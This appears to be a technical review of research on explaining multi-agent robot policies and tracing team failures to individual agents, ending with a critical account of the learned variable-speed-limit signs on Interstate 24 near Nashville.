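Twenty people compared the new summaries with separate graphs for each robot. They answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task had to come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new summaries and 3.1 with the graphs. The new summaries were shown as a table of tasks and a list of rules about their order, so the simpler format may explain part of the improvement. Of seven ratings, including understanding, satisfaction and trust, only completeness improved significantly, even though participants knew their scores before giving the ratings.

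In a second study, 21 people used explanations to predict what the robots would do. With the new explanations, they did better on "when", "why not" and "what" questions, took no longer, and gave higher ratings on all seven scales. One question asked whether a robot would succeed in rescuing a victim, and participants could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no". The comparison explanations listed only conditions that were certain, which gave participants little reason to choose "maybe", so part of the new explanations' advantage came from the design of the test.

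Participants in the two studies were 22.6 and 24 years old on average, and the researchers recruited them through university mailing lists. They answered an online survey about robots in a grid world, and the prediction study used only four robots and four tasks. Even the computational tests used no more than nine agents. The studies show that people with no special training can learn something about a small team from a good summary, but not whether a control-room operator could use one during an emergency.

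### Explaining a strategy to a human teammate

People who work alongside robots have to act on an explanation as well as understand it. In *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023) recruited 49 people to play two computer games with simulated robots. In one game, set in a maze, one player had to stand on a button to open a door while the other fetched a jewel. In the other, a person and two robots had to avoid colliding as they crossed paths.

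Before the first game, some participants saw "landmarks", situations that every successful run of a strategy passes through. Others saw a video of the strategy, a video that paused at the landmarks, or nothing. In the maze, people who saw landmarks in either form finished faster than those who saw nothing, but the plain video did not help significantly. In the collision game, all three explanations helped.

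Participants then practised several strategies and then met a new robot that chose a strategy without announcing it. Those who had received explanations did no better than the others. Pandya and colleagues think repeated practice was enough to prepare everyone. Explanations can thus help a newcomer adopt a team's convention quickly, but these results provide no evidence that they prepare people for a partner with a different convention.

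The researchers had first tried a learned policy in the maze, but in a pilot test with one of the strategies, the robot finished the game with only 25% of participants. They replaced the policy with a planner that moves the robot from one landmark to the next. The explanations therefore matched the robot's behaviour by design, which engineers cannot assume for a trained neural network.

### Satisfying, useful and faithful explanations

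An explanation can satisfy people, help them predict what the team will do, or be faithful to the policy, and it may do one of these well and another badly. In the 2022 study by Boggess and colleagues, people answered half as many questions correctly with the animation as with the chart, but rated the animation at least as highly for understanding, reliability and trust. In the 2023 study, ratings of completeness did not differ significantly, although the comparison explanations left out reasons that people needed. People may not notice that something is missing, so satisfaction ratings are weak evidence that an operator understands a system.

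It is better to measure prediction and trust separately, as *ReShap* (2026) does for single agents playing Atari games. In one task, participants use a readable version of the policy to work out the agent's next action. In another, they watch clips of the original and readable policies and rate how much they trust each agent's decisions.

Correct predictions do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Suppose staff learn from an explanation that A always enters the aisle before B, and this has held in every run so far. A's network may be responding to a yellow line on the wall at A's end. If so, the staff will predict correctly only until someone repaints the wall. A faithful explanation may also be no help in making predictions, as with a printout of every number in the network, which staff could not interpret.

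To test faithfulness, researchers have to compare the explanation with the policy's behaviour in new situations, including when a robot has stopped. In the studies by Boggess, Kraus and Feng, many questions began with "Based on the explanation", so a correct answer mainly shows that the participant applied the explanation properly. The explanations in these studies also depend on sampled runs. An event that happens once in 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100, and it may be the event an operator most needs to know about. Finding out which robot caused a particular accident is a separate problem.

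### Policies built to be readable

Engineers can avoid the question of faithfulness by letting a readable policy, such as a decision tree, control the robots. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the other robot is less than two metres away. A tree of depth four needs at most four tests per decision.

VIPER, a method for single agents, trains a tree to imitate a neural network. The tree controls the agent for a while, the network supplies the action it would have chosen in each situation, and the program trains a new tree on the growing collection of examples. Situations in which a mistake is costly receive more weight:

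w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected reward if the network acts, and the minimum is the expected reward after the worst available action. If V(s) is 0.80 in both places, but the minimum is 0.20 at the aisle and 0.79 on the open floor, the aisle gets 60 times as much weight.

Training each agent's decision tree separately can lose the coordination between agents. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead grows all the trees together, one level at a time. It predicts how the other agents' finished trees will act, and drops training examples in which too few agents would act correctly. In one game, two defenders had to cover two targets. With separately trained trees, both defenders mostly attended to the same target, but with MAVIPER they usually attended to different ones.

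When one agent used a MAVIPER tree of depth six or less and the others kept their networks, the team achieved at least 75% of its original performance in most tests. That figure doesn't apply to teams in which every agent uses a tree. In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) tested such teams with trees of depth four and introduced HYDRAVIPER, a faster method that gives more weight to situations that matter for the team as a whole.

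| Task | Measure | Neural networks | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents covering three targets | Penalty (lower is better) | 123 | 144 | 144 |
| Two defenders against an adversary | Reward (higher is better) | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Three traffic signals, Cologne | Queue (lower is better) | 18.9 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| Seven traffic signals, Ingolstadt | Queue (lower is better) | 23.0 | 24.3 | 19.8 |

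The trees performed about 18% worse than the networks at covering targets. In simulated Ingolstadt traffic, however, HYDRAVIPER's trees produced queues 14% shorter than the networks they imitated did. The program tests trees from 100 rounds of training and keeps the best, which may have helped. Readable policies therefore don't always perform worse, although the traffic results cover only small road networks.

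Neither paper tested whether people understand the trees. A person can follow one signal's decision through four tests, but a tree of this depth can end in 16 ways, and seven trees together can end in about 268 million combinations. Someone who understands every tree may still be unable to predict a traffic jam caused by their interaction.

Engineers can also keep the neural network in control and use a tree only to describe it, as in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). The explanation is wrong whenever the tree and the network disagree. If each of ten robots has a tree that agrees with its network 98% of the time, and the disagreements are independent, all ten trees are right only 82% of the time. Scores like those in the table don't measure this agreement, because a tree can earn the same reward as a network while behaving differently.

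### Evidence from professional operators

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), professional air traffic controllers commented aloud as they watched two programs, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated aircraft. Displays marked the aircraft that each program treated as relevant to a decision. The controllers noticed that Hawk gave too much weight to the risk of a fast aircraft catching up with a slower one. The difference in speed was only 12 knots, so closing a gap of five nautical miles would take 25 minutes. The display helped the controllers diagnose this mistake, but their comments don't measure how often they could have predicted the program's next instruction.

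In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) explain that Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, Falcon searches for efficient flight paths, and each directs all the aircraft in its area. So neither program is a learned team. Their study did not test explanations, but it shows what experienced observers can judge. Instructors from NATS, which trains air traffic controllers in the UK, graded the programs much as they grade trainees. At least seven instructors scored each of 19 half-hour runs, and they agreed with each other about as well on the programs as on human trainees.

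In one assessment, Hawk kept all aircraft far enough apart, but the instructors found six cases in which it had not ensured that they would stay apart. Controllers learn to give instructions that remain safe even if the wind changes or a pilot responds late. A score based only on the distances between aircraft would have missed these cases. Experts could judge learned teams in the same way if they can see what the teams are planning.

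The right amount of detail also depends on when the operator receives it. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) recommends giving air traffic controllers information when they are less busy. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that replays how a program resolved each conflict, for later review. According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a simulated copy of UK airspace, explanations should suit the assessor's expertise and the time available. European aviation guidance also lists the validity of explanations as an objective.

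This work is at an earlier stage for learned controllers. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes a learned assistant with built-in explanations, but leaves validation in more realistic traffic to future work. In power grids, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI-based decision aids used in a control room, and recommends introducing such tools gradually so that operators can learn how they work and come to trust them.

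A more demanding test would switch off one controller in a simulated grid and give only half the operators an explanation of the team's joint policy. Researchers could then measure how many in each group correctly predict what the remaining controllers will do, and how many intervene in time.

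## Methods for tracing a team failure to one agent

After an accident, an operator has to decide which robot to repair. The faulty robot may not be the first one that behaved abnormally. Suppose robots A and B are at opposite ends of an aisle, and a small error in A's position sensor makes A wait slightly too far into the aisle. A's behaviour looks almost normal. B is approaching, at a spot where a small change in what it observes can switch its policy between waiting and driving in, and A's position makes B switch back and forth. The logs show B failing first, but replacing B would not fix A's sensor.

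*Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures in which the first agent fails slowly and a later one fails dramatically. Its method finds the agent that became unstable earliest, then checks whether another agent caused the instability.

### Following a failure back to its source

Stage one measures how sensitive each agent's decision is to small changes in what it observes. Suppose B's policy gives waiting a probability of 0.90. The method computes a cost J, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.11 and rises as the policy becomes less committed to waiting. It then shifts B's observation o by a small amount η and compares the new cost with a straight-line prediction:

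error = J(o + η) − [ J(o) + ∇J(o) · η ]

Here ∇J(o) is the slope of the cost at the original observation. If the straight line predicts a cost of 0.12 but the actual cost is 0.60, the error is 0.48 and the probability of waiting has dropped to 0.55. A large error means a tiny change in input can change what B does. The method estimates each agent's normal range of error from fault-free runs and flags an agent whose error goes well beyond it.

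Stage two uses the critic, a value network that estimates how good a joint action is. Starting from the first flagged agent, it works as follows:

1. It calculates how strongly a small change in each other agent's action would affect the flagged agent's estimated value, and whether the critic's curvature would amplify or dampen that effect.
2. It looks back over the last few steps and keeps only the moments of amplification.
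3. For each other agent, it adds up how far that agent's stage-one error was from normal at those moments, giving recent moments more weight.
4. It moves to the agent with the highest total and repeats the calculation from there, until no total is large enough to matter or the trail returns to an agent already on it.

The method also draws a graph of how the failure spread. Each arrow shows a likely route from one agent to another, with labels for how strong the influence was, how often it was amplifying and how long the failure took to travel. In one simulated run with five agents, the researchers attacked agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. Stage one flagged agent 1 at step 7, while agent 3's error stayed fairly small. Stage two traced the failure back to agent 3.

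The tests used 500 episodes for each team size in Simple Spread, a game where agents must cover a set of landmarks, and 100 episodes of a StarCraft II battle with three agents. The researchers trained the teams with MADDPG or with HATRPO, which limits how far each update can change a policy.

| Task | Training method | Source found by stage one | Downstream flags corrected by stage two | Source found by both stages |
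|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft II | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
| StarCraft II | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

Together, the two stages found the source in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases. Most of this accuracy came from stage one, so the first agent to look unstable was usually the source in these tests. For MADDPG on StarCraft, stage two raised accuracy from 84% to only 88%, although correcting 70.8% of all the errors would have raised it to about 95%. Either the correction rate leaves out a common type of error, or stage two also changed some correct answers.

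The graph's arrows are less well supported than the identification of the source. To test the arrows, the researchers made one agent take the same harmful action at two moments, one when the critic indicated a strong, amplifying influence on a teammate and one when it did not. If the arrows are correct, the teammate should stay unstable longer in the first case. It did in 71% to 82% of comparisons in Simple Spread, but in only 55% and 60% in StarCraft, where chance would give 50%.

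Shefin and colleagues assume that each failure starts with a single agent. This was true in their tests because they created the failures by attacking one agent at a time, but it doesn't hold for common-cause failures, which come from a defect the agents share. The method would probably still identify one agent, and an operator who replaced it would leave the defect in all the others.

### Four robots on a platform

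Sometimes a team failure has no single agent as its source. Suppose a platform can carry two robots but collapses under three or more. Four robots drive onto it together, and it collapses. If any one of them had stayed off, the other three would still have collapsed it.

Under the but-for test, a robot's action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without that action. Suppose a platform collapses under four robots but would also have collapsed under any three of them. Keeping any one robot off would not have prevented the collapse, so the test doesn't identify any of them as a cause.

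Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by considering situations that differ slightly from what happened. An agent's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent. If B had stayed off, A would have been one of three robots on the platform, and A's choice would have decided whether it collapsed. So k is 1, and A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same is true of the other robots. Chockler and Halpern's own example is an election won by 11 votes to 0, in which five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

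The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain or cost among players. It imagines the robots driving onto the platform one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each robot the average amount of harm that its arrival adds. Robot i's value is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a group of robots that does not include i, |S| is its size, n is the number of robots, and v is 1 if a group would bring the platform down and 0 otherwise. A's arrival changes the outcome only when exactly two robots are already there. Three pairs are possible, each with a weight of 2! × 1! / 4!, or 1/12, so A's value is 1/4. Counting arrival orders also gives 1/4, because the third robot to arrive always causes the collapse and A is third in 6 of the 24 possible orders.

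| Measure | What it asks about a robot | Result for each robot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Would the platform have held if this robot alone had stayed off? | Not a cause | No one named |
| Chockler-Halpern degree | How many others would have had to stay off before this robot's choice was decisive? | 1/2 | 2 |
| Shapley value | How often does this robot's arrival cause the collapse, over all orders? | 1/4 | 1 |

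The methods give different answers because they measure different things. Only the Shapley value divides the harm into shares. *AUDITA* (2026), which presents an auditing method for multi-agent systems, points out that Chockler-Halpern degrees need not add up to 1. An insurer that read "1/2" as half the damage would charge for the platform twice. With only three robots on the platform, each would pass the but-for test and have a degree of responsibility of 1 but a Shapley value of 1/3.

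The NESS test, from legal theory, is another way to deal with surplus causes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares it with this approach. Under the test, an action is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. Robots A, B and C together are enough to bring the platform down, but B and C alone are not, so A counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, so does every other robot.

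The results also depend on how much detail the investigator puts into the model. In an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If the model records only who threw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also records which rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree is 0 and Suzy's is either 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the investigator allows a hypothetical case in which Billy throws and misses.

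### Blame for decisions over time

A robot team makes thousands of decisions, and each one affects the situation its members face next. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) therefore measures blame by the average reward the team loses, which is the gap between what it would earn under the best possible joint policy and what it earns under its actual one. For any group of agents, the method gives how much of this gap the group could close by changing its own policies while the other agents kept theirs.

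They compared several ways of dividing the gap. One of their tests has the same structure as the platform: four agents all choose the wrong action, and at least two have to change before the team does any better. Applied to that case, the formulas give these results:

| Method | Blame per agent, as a share of the loss | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution (what the agent could gain by changing alone) | 0% | 0% |
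| Average participation (the researchers' own method) | 18% | 73% |
| Shapley value | 25% | 100% |
| Banzhaf index (like Shapley, but with equal weight for every group) | 37.5% | 150% |

Marginal contribution can also assign too much blame. If any one of the four agents could have fixed the problem alone, each of them receives the blame for the entire loss.

The agents' Shapley values always add up to the full loss, but the method can penalise an agent for helping. Suppose the best joint policy earns 10, and agent A has a bad habit of stopping at the entrance to the aisle. Agent B can follow an ordinary policy or one that works around A's habit.

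| | B's ordinary policy | B's workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Team's reward now | 6 | 7 |
| Highest reward if only A changed | 9 | 7 |
| B's blame by Shapley value | 1 | 1.5 |

With two agents, B's blame is the average of what the team could gain if B alone changed and what would still be missing if A alone did its best. These amounts are 1 and 1 under B's ordinary policy, and 0 and 3 under the workaround, which is the best B can do while A keeps its habit. The workaround raises the team's reward, but it also raises B's blame from 1 to 1.5 because it would limit what the team could gain if A improved. A company that paid its suppliers according to such scores would discourage B's maker from accommodating A's faults.

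Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no formula for assigning blame can meet four conditions at once: it distributes the full loss, treats equal contributors equally, gives no blame to agents that never make a difference, and never gives an agent more blame for performing better. In a simulation with two agents, one could override the other's moves. The overriding agent performed best when it had a correct model of its partner, but the Shapley value did not give it the least blame in that case. Average participation did, although it left part of the loss unassigned.

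These calculations use the agents' policies, which an investigator may have to estimate from logs. When the researchers put the best estimate into the Shapley formula, the result typically overstated agents' blame, and the error grew with uncertainty. They also designed versions that never assign an agent more blame than it would get if the policies were fully known. They named this property after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. These versions assign less blame in total, and an investigator may learn little from them when uncertainty is high.

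### Explaining one accident

An investigator usually wants to explain a particular accident, which requires working out what would have happened if a robot had acted differently. Suppose robot A's policy is to park in front of an emergency exit at 10:00, or at 10:01 if it is not already there. It parks at 10:00, and an alarm sounds at 10:02. Preventing only the first action would not have kept the exit clear. A but-for test that considers sets of actions therefore identifies parking at 10:00 and staying put at 10:01 together as the cause.

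*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses a similar case and rejects this answer, because in the alternative history A would have had different information when deciding at 10:01. Under the paper's definition, an action can be part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the alternative history. The definition treats other actions that have to change as background conditions.

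Researchers tested definitions of cause on a card game for teams of two. In one short game that ended in a draw, they used their own definition to find 19 minimal sets of changes that would have led to a win. As the formulas for assigning responsibility took more of this information into account, most of the responsibility shifted from one player to the other. In a larger sample of games, the researchers corrected the flaws they had identified in older definitions. The largest total change this made to the players' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the formula.

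An early action can also cause a failure by changing what other agents do later. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates this indirect effect from the action's direct effect in a simulated sepsis case where a clinician accepts an AI assistant's advice and the treatment fails. Rejecting the advice at one step would have given an 82% chance of success. About 46% of the effect of rejecting it came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest came from the direct influence on the patient's condition.

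Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, apply the Shapley value to accidents involving physical machines. For each step of a recorded crash, their program calculates how likely a crash would have been if a chosen group of vehicles had acted as safely as possible at that step, the others had done what they actually did, and all vehicles had acted as safely as possible from the next step on. It adds up these probabilities over all steps, calculates Shapley values and scales them to sum to 1. The researchers tried it on three crash types from the US road safety agency NHTSA, which they recreated in a driving simulator.

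| Crash | Shares of responsibility | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian while another car drives beside it | Car that hit the pedestrian 1, other car 0 | 3.0 seconds |
| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle, with an SUV nearby | Car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, SUV 0 | 88.5 seconds |
| An SUV leaving a petrol station merges into the path of a truck | SUV 1, truck 0 | 1.6 seconds |

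These results are plausible, but the researchers did not compare them with the conclusions of crash investigators. The roads had at most 12 possible positions, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. To save time, Niu and colleagues suggest first excluding every agent that could not have made the crash noticeably less likely by acting differently on its own. This shortcut would exclude all four robots in the platform example, for the same reason that the but-for test identifies none of them. The method also does not yet cover pile-ups, in which one collision leads to the next.

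### What an investigator needs

The methods require different kinds of evidence, and an outside investigator may find some of it hard to obtain.

| Method | Records | Models and access |
|---|---|---|
| Shefin and colleagues | Every agent's observations and actions, including from runs without faults | The trained policies and a critic that accepts all the agents' actions as input |
| Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2021 | Enough behaviour to estimate the policies, if they are not available | A model of the environment and the team's reward |
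| Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2022 | The full history of the incident, including chance events | All the policies and a causal model of the environment |
| Niu and colleagues | The positions and actions of all vehicles before the crash | A model of how actions change positions, but not the vehicles' policies |

Niu and colleagues' method is the most practical for someone without access to the manufacturers' software, because video can supply the positions it uses. Shefin and colleagues' method requires the most access to the networks. Some training methods, including HATRPO, produce a critic that does not take actions as input, so the researchers had to train an extra critic for the analysis.

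Operators have to prepare for an investigation before anything goes wrong by keeping a copy of the exact policy each robot is running. They also need to synchronise the robots' clocks so that investigators can tell from the logs which robot failed first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that without suitable logs, investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of events.

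Even perfect logs record only what happened. Suppose A hit B without braking, on a floor where braking works 80% of the time. The log cannot show whether braking would have worked that time. Several causal models can fit the same records and lead to different answers, so Triantafyllou and colleagues must make extra assumptions about how chance works. Searching for causes is also slow, because deciding whether something was an actual cause is NP-hard in general. *AUDITA* therefore searches exhaustively, but only within a limited slice of the incident.

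Experts with different ideas of the correct strategy may reasonably blame different steps for the same failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore proposes that investigators list the plausible points of failure with a reason for each.

### Why a causal share is not a finding of fault

Dividing responsibility by causal contribution can assign less of it to the party that took less care. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) considers two vehicles that approach an icy junction and crash because neither brakes. Braking would have given the first vehicle an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance. The paper's Shapley-based method gives the first vehicle a responsibility of 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first had more power to prevent the crash. The remaining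 0.12 is the probability that both would have slid into the junction even if they had braked. If the second vehicle was less likely to stop because its owner neglected the tyres, that neglect reduced its share of responsibility.

Fault also depends on what someone knew or should have known. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a doctor gives a patient with high blood pressure a drug that kills him. The doctor may be fully responsible in the causal sense, but the degree of blame is zero if the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for such patients. A lawyer could reply that the doctor should have known. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out intentions and available alternatives, which both matter to moral judgement. Niu and colleagues likewise leave out traffic law and driving conventions, so their split is equal even though only one driver was making a U-turn.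 Courts apply their own rules on causation and proof.

The answer also depends on who counts as an agent. Suppose company X owns three of the robots and company Y owns the fourth. Adding up the robots' Shapley values gives X 3/4 and Y 1/4. But if the investigator treats each company as one agent, X's share is 1 and Y's is 0, because X's three robots would have brought the platform down without Y's, and Y's could not have done so alone. Neither calculation assigns a share to the engineer who could have added a guard limiting the platform to two robots, because the engineer is not one of the agents in the model.

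## Field trials on public roads

On Interstate 24 southeast of Nashville, morning traffic often moves in stop-and-go waves, and a car's speed can swing by more than 50 miles per hour. Drivers who come upon slow traffic unprepared may hit the car in front. The Tennessee Department of Transportation therefore installed 67 overhead signs, about half a mile apart along 17 miles of the road, to lower the speed limit before drivers reach a jam.

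The variable speed limit signs went into service on 20 June 2023 with hand-written rules. On 8 March 2024 a learned joint policy took over, resetting all the limits every 30 seconds. It made about 34 million decisions in its first six months. Zhang and colleagues, who built it, describe it as the first deployment of multi-agent reinforcement learning for variable speed limits.

### How the signs learned

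Each sign is an agent that observes five numbers:

- the traffic speed at its own radar sensor
- the occupancy there, which is the share of time that vehicles are in the sensor's view
- the speed at the next sign upstream, where the traffic is coming from
- the occupancy at that upstream sign
- the limit that the next sign downstream has just chosen

A jam several miles ahead affects a sign only through the choice made by the next sign downstream. The speeds and occupancies are averaged over 90 seconds, which reduces noise but delays the agent's response.

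The agent chooses 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. Its reward has three parts, each with a weight w:

r = w₁ × adaptability + w₂ × safety + w₃ × mobility

Each agent has its own reward. The adaptability term penalises high limits in congested traffic, the safety term rewards limits that step down smoothly towards the end of a queue, and the mobility term rewards high limits when traffic allows them. A sign that always showed 30 would avoid the congestion penalty but receive little mobility reward. Because the rewards are separate, coordination comes from the safety term and from the downstream neighbour's choice.

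Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents with MAPPO on a simulated seven-mile stretch with a busy on-ramp. Heavy traffic entered for an hour and then fell by half, so a jam formed and then cleared. The simulation assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, but each of those drivers also slows the cars behind. Each agent needs the same five numbers regardless of how many signs there are, so the engineers could copy the network to more signs without retraining. They tested it on 34 simulated westbound signs and later used it on all 67 real ones.

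All the copies run in one software system connected to the state's traffic management centre. The software can check the whole row of limits before it posts any of them, and the signs don't have to coordinate by radio, as separate robots might. However, a fault in that system could affect every sign.

### From open-loop to closed-loop use

From January to early March 2024, the policy ran in an open-loop test. It received live traffic data and chose speed limits, but the signs did not show them. The engineers could therefore find and correct bad choices without risk to drivers, but they could not learn how drivers would respond. On 8 March the engineers closed the loop, so the policy's choices began to influence the traffic it observed next.

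The policy does not learn on the road, and changes reach the signs only through software releases. Each release runs for about a month on live data in a test system, then goes through acceptance tests with the state's own software. By December 2024 the engineers had put 16 releases through this process. Some of them refined the learned algorithm, so the operating record may cover more than one version of it.

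### The mask and the three guards

Before an agent chooses, a mask removes every limit more than 10 mph above the one its downstream neighbour has chosen. This enforces the federal rule on slowdowns. Three guards then correct the result:

1. **Speed matching.** If the policy chooses 30, the guard replaces it with the actual traffic speed rounded up to the next multiple of 10, within the mask's limit. It also does this if the policy chooses 70 in dense traffic. Choices of 40, 50 and 60 pass unchanged.
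2. **Local maximum.** The guard lowers any limit that exceeds the legal maximum at that sign.
3. **Debouncing.** If a single sign shows a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it, the guard lowers it to the higher of those two limits.

Suppose there are two slow patches of traffic on a stretch with six signs. Sign 1 is furthest downstream and chooses first.

| Sign | Traffic speed (mph) | Limits the mask allows | Policy's choice | After speed matching | Posted limit |
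|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63, light traffic | 30 to 70 | 70 | 70 | 55 (local maximum) |
| 2 | 34 | 30 to 70 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 45 | 30 to 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 (debouncing) |
| 4 | 26 | 30 to 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 52 | 30 to 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 64 | 30 to 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A driver passes the signs in the opposite order and sees 50, 40, 30, 40, 40 and 55. Without the mask, sign 5 could have shown 60 just before the 30. Without debouncing, sign 3 would have shown 50 between a 30 and a 40.

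An earlier paper, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), states the debouncing rule differently. In its version, the middle sign drops to the lower of its neighbours' limits, so sign 3 would show 30 and drivers would have to stay at 30 for another half mile.

The state required speed matching so that it could easily explain the limits to motorists who knew nothing about the policy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out more unusual ways of breaking up traffic waves, such as holding cars well below the speed of the surrounding traffic. The requirement may therefore have reduced the policy's performance.

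### How often the policy decided

The share of decisions that passed through the guards unchanged depends on which signs and hours are included.

| Signs and hours | Policy's choice stood | Speed matching | Local maximum | Debouncing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All westbound | 81.3% | 1.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% |
| All eastbound | 87.4% | 2.6% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Westbound, standard maximum | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0 | 0.3% |
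| Eastbound, standard maximum | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0 | 0.3% |
| Westbound, standard maximum, peak hours | 93.0% | 5.2% | 0 | 1.8% |
| Eastbound, standard maximum, peak hours | 86.5% | 11.7% | 0 | 1.8% |

The widely quoted figure of 98% covers only signs with the standard maximum of 70 mph. Six signs in each direction have a lower maximum, which is not among the five numbers an agent observes. In light traffic the policy keeps choosing 70 at these signs, and the guard keeps lowering it. Westbound, this happened in about nine out of ten decisions at those signs. Parameter sharing made the system easy to scale, but it also gave these signs a policy that did not suit their lower maximum.

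The speed-matching guard makes more corrections at peak hours because traffic speeds vary more and the policy's outputs of 30 and 70 are more often far from actual speeds. Eastbound traffic may need more correction because the engineers trained and tested the policy on simulated westbound traffic.

The 98% is also less impressive than it sounds, because it counts a choice as the policy's own even if the mask had removed the option the policy would otherwise have taken. The signs work around the clock, so many decisions come when traffic is light and 70 is obviously right. Even a 2% correction rate means about 3,000 corrections a day on the 55 standard signs. A decision that passes the guards meets the operating rules but is not necessarily the safest one.

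### Better warnings than the old rules

Zhang and colleagues compared the learned policy with the old rules on the same traffic during 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. The learned policy controlled the signs while the rules ran in the background. Cameras recorded traffic along four miles of the road, and the researchers used the recordings to work out what a driver would have encountered. A sign should have shown 30 whenever a driver would have slowed to below 30 mph before reaching the next sign.

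The learned policy gave this warning in 88.6% of the cases that needed it, and the rules did so in 74.4%. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% and 1.7%. This is the best evidence that learning itself helped, because both algorithms received the same data at the same time. However, the comparison covers only one direction, one month and seven signs.

The measured success rate depended heavily on the evaluation data. When the researchers evaluated the policy with the same coarse radar data it receives, its success rate appeared to be 98.0%. An operator who evaluates a controller with its own sensors can therefore miss most of its failures. Better sensors would also help the policy, whose success rate rose to 94.0% in a test with camera data as input. The US Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision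 Support* (2026), which summarizes lessons from the project, recommends building such models only after the sensors are working reliably.

When a crash or another unusual event caused congestion, the learned policy responded in less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rules and more than nine minutes for a report to reach the traffic centre's database. Some staff at the centre now treat an unexpected drop in the limits as a sign of a possible crash and check the nearby cameras.

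### What happened to crashes

The safety evidence is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared the year before the signs went into service in June 2023 with the year after.

| Crashes per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| While signs showed reduced limits, or would have | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier one | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

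The paper's abstract reports a 26% lower crash rate but does not show how it was calculated. The figure equals the 14% fall plus the 12% rise. If crashes at other times show what would have happened without the signs, the reduction should be calculated as a ratio, which gives about 24%. The total number of crashes hardly changed, but traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5%.

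The 14% fall, from about 221 crashes in one year to 190 in the next, could be due to chance. If crashes are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The classification is also uncertain. There were no signs in the first year, so the researchers fed old traffic data into the algorithm to estimate when the signs would have shown reduced limits. If this method overestimated how often limits would have been reduced, it put some of the first year's crashes in the first row of the table when they belonged in the second. That would produce a fall in the first row and a rise in the second, with little change in the total.

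The state's final report gives the same monthly figures, so it does not independently confirm the 14%. The US Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) summarises that report and attributes the reduction to the AI system. However, the old rules controlled the signs until the last 15 weeks of the year in question, when the learned policy took over.

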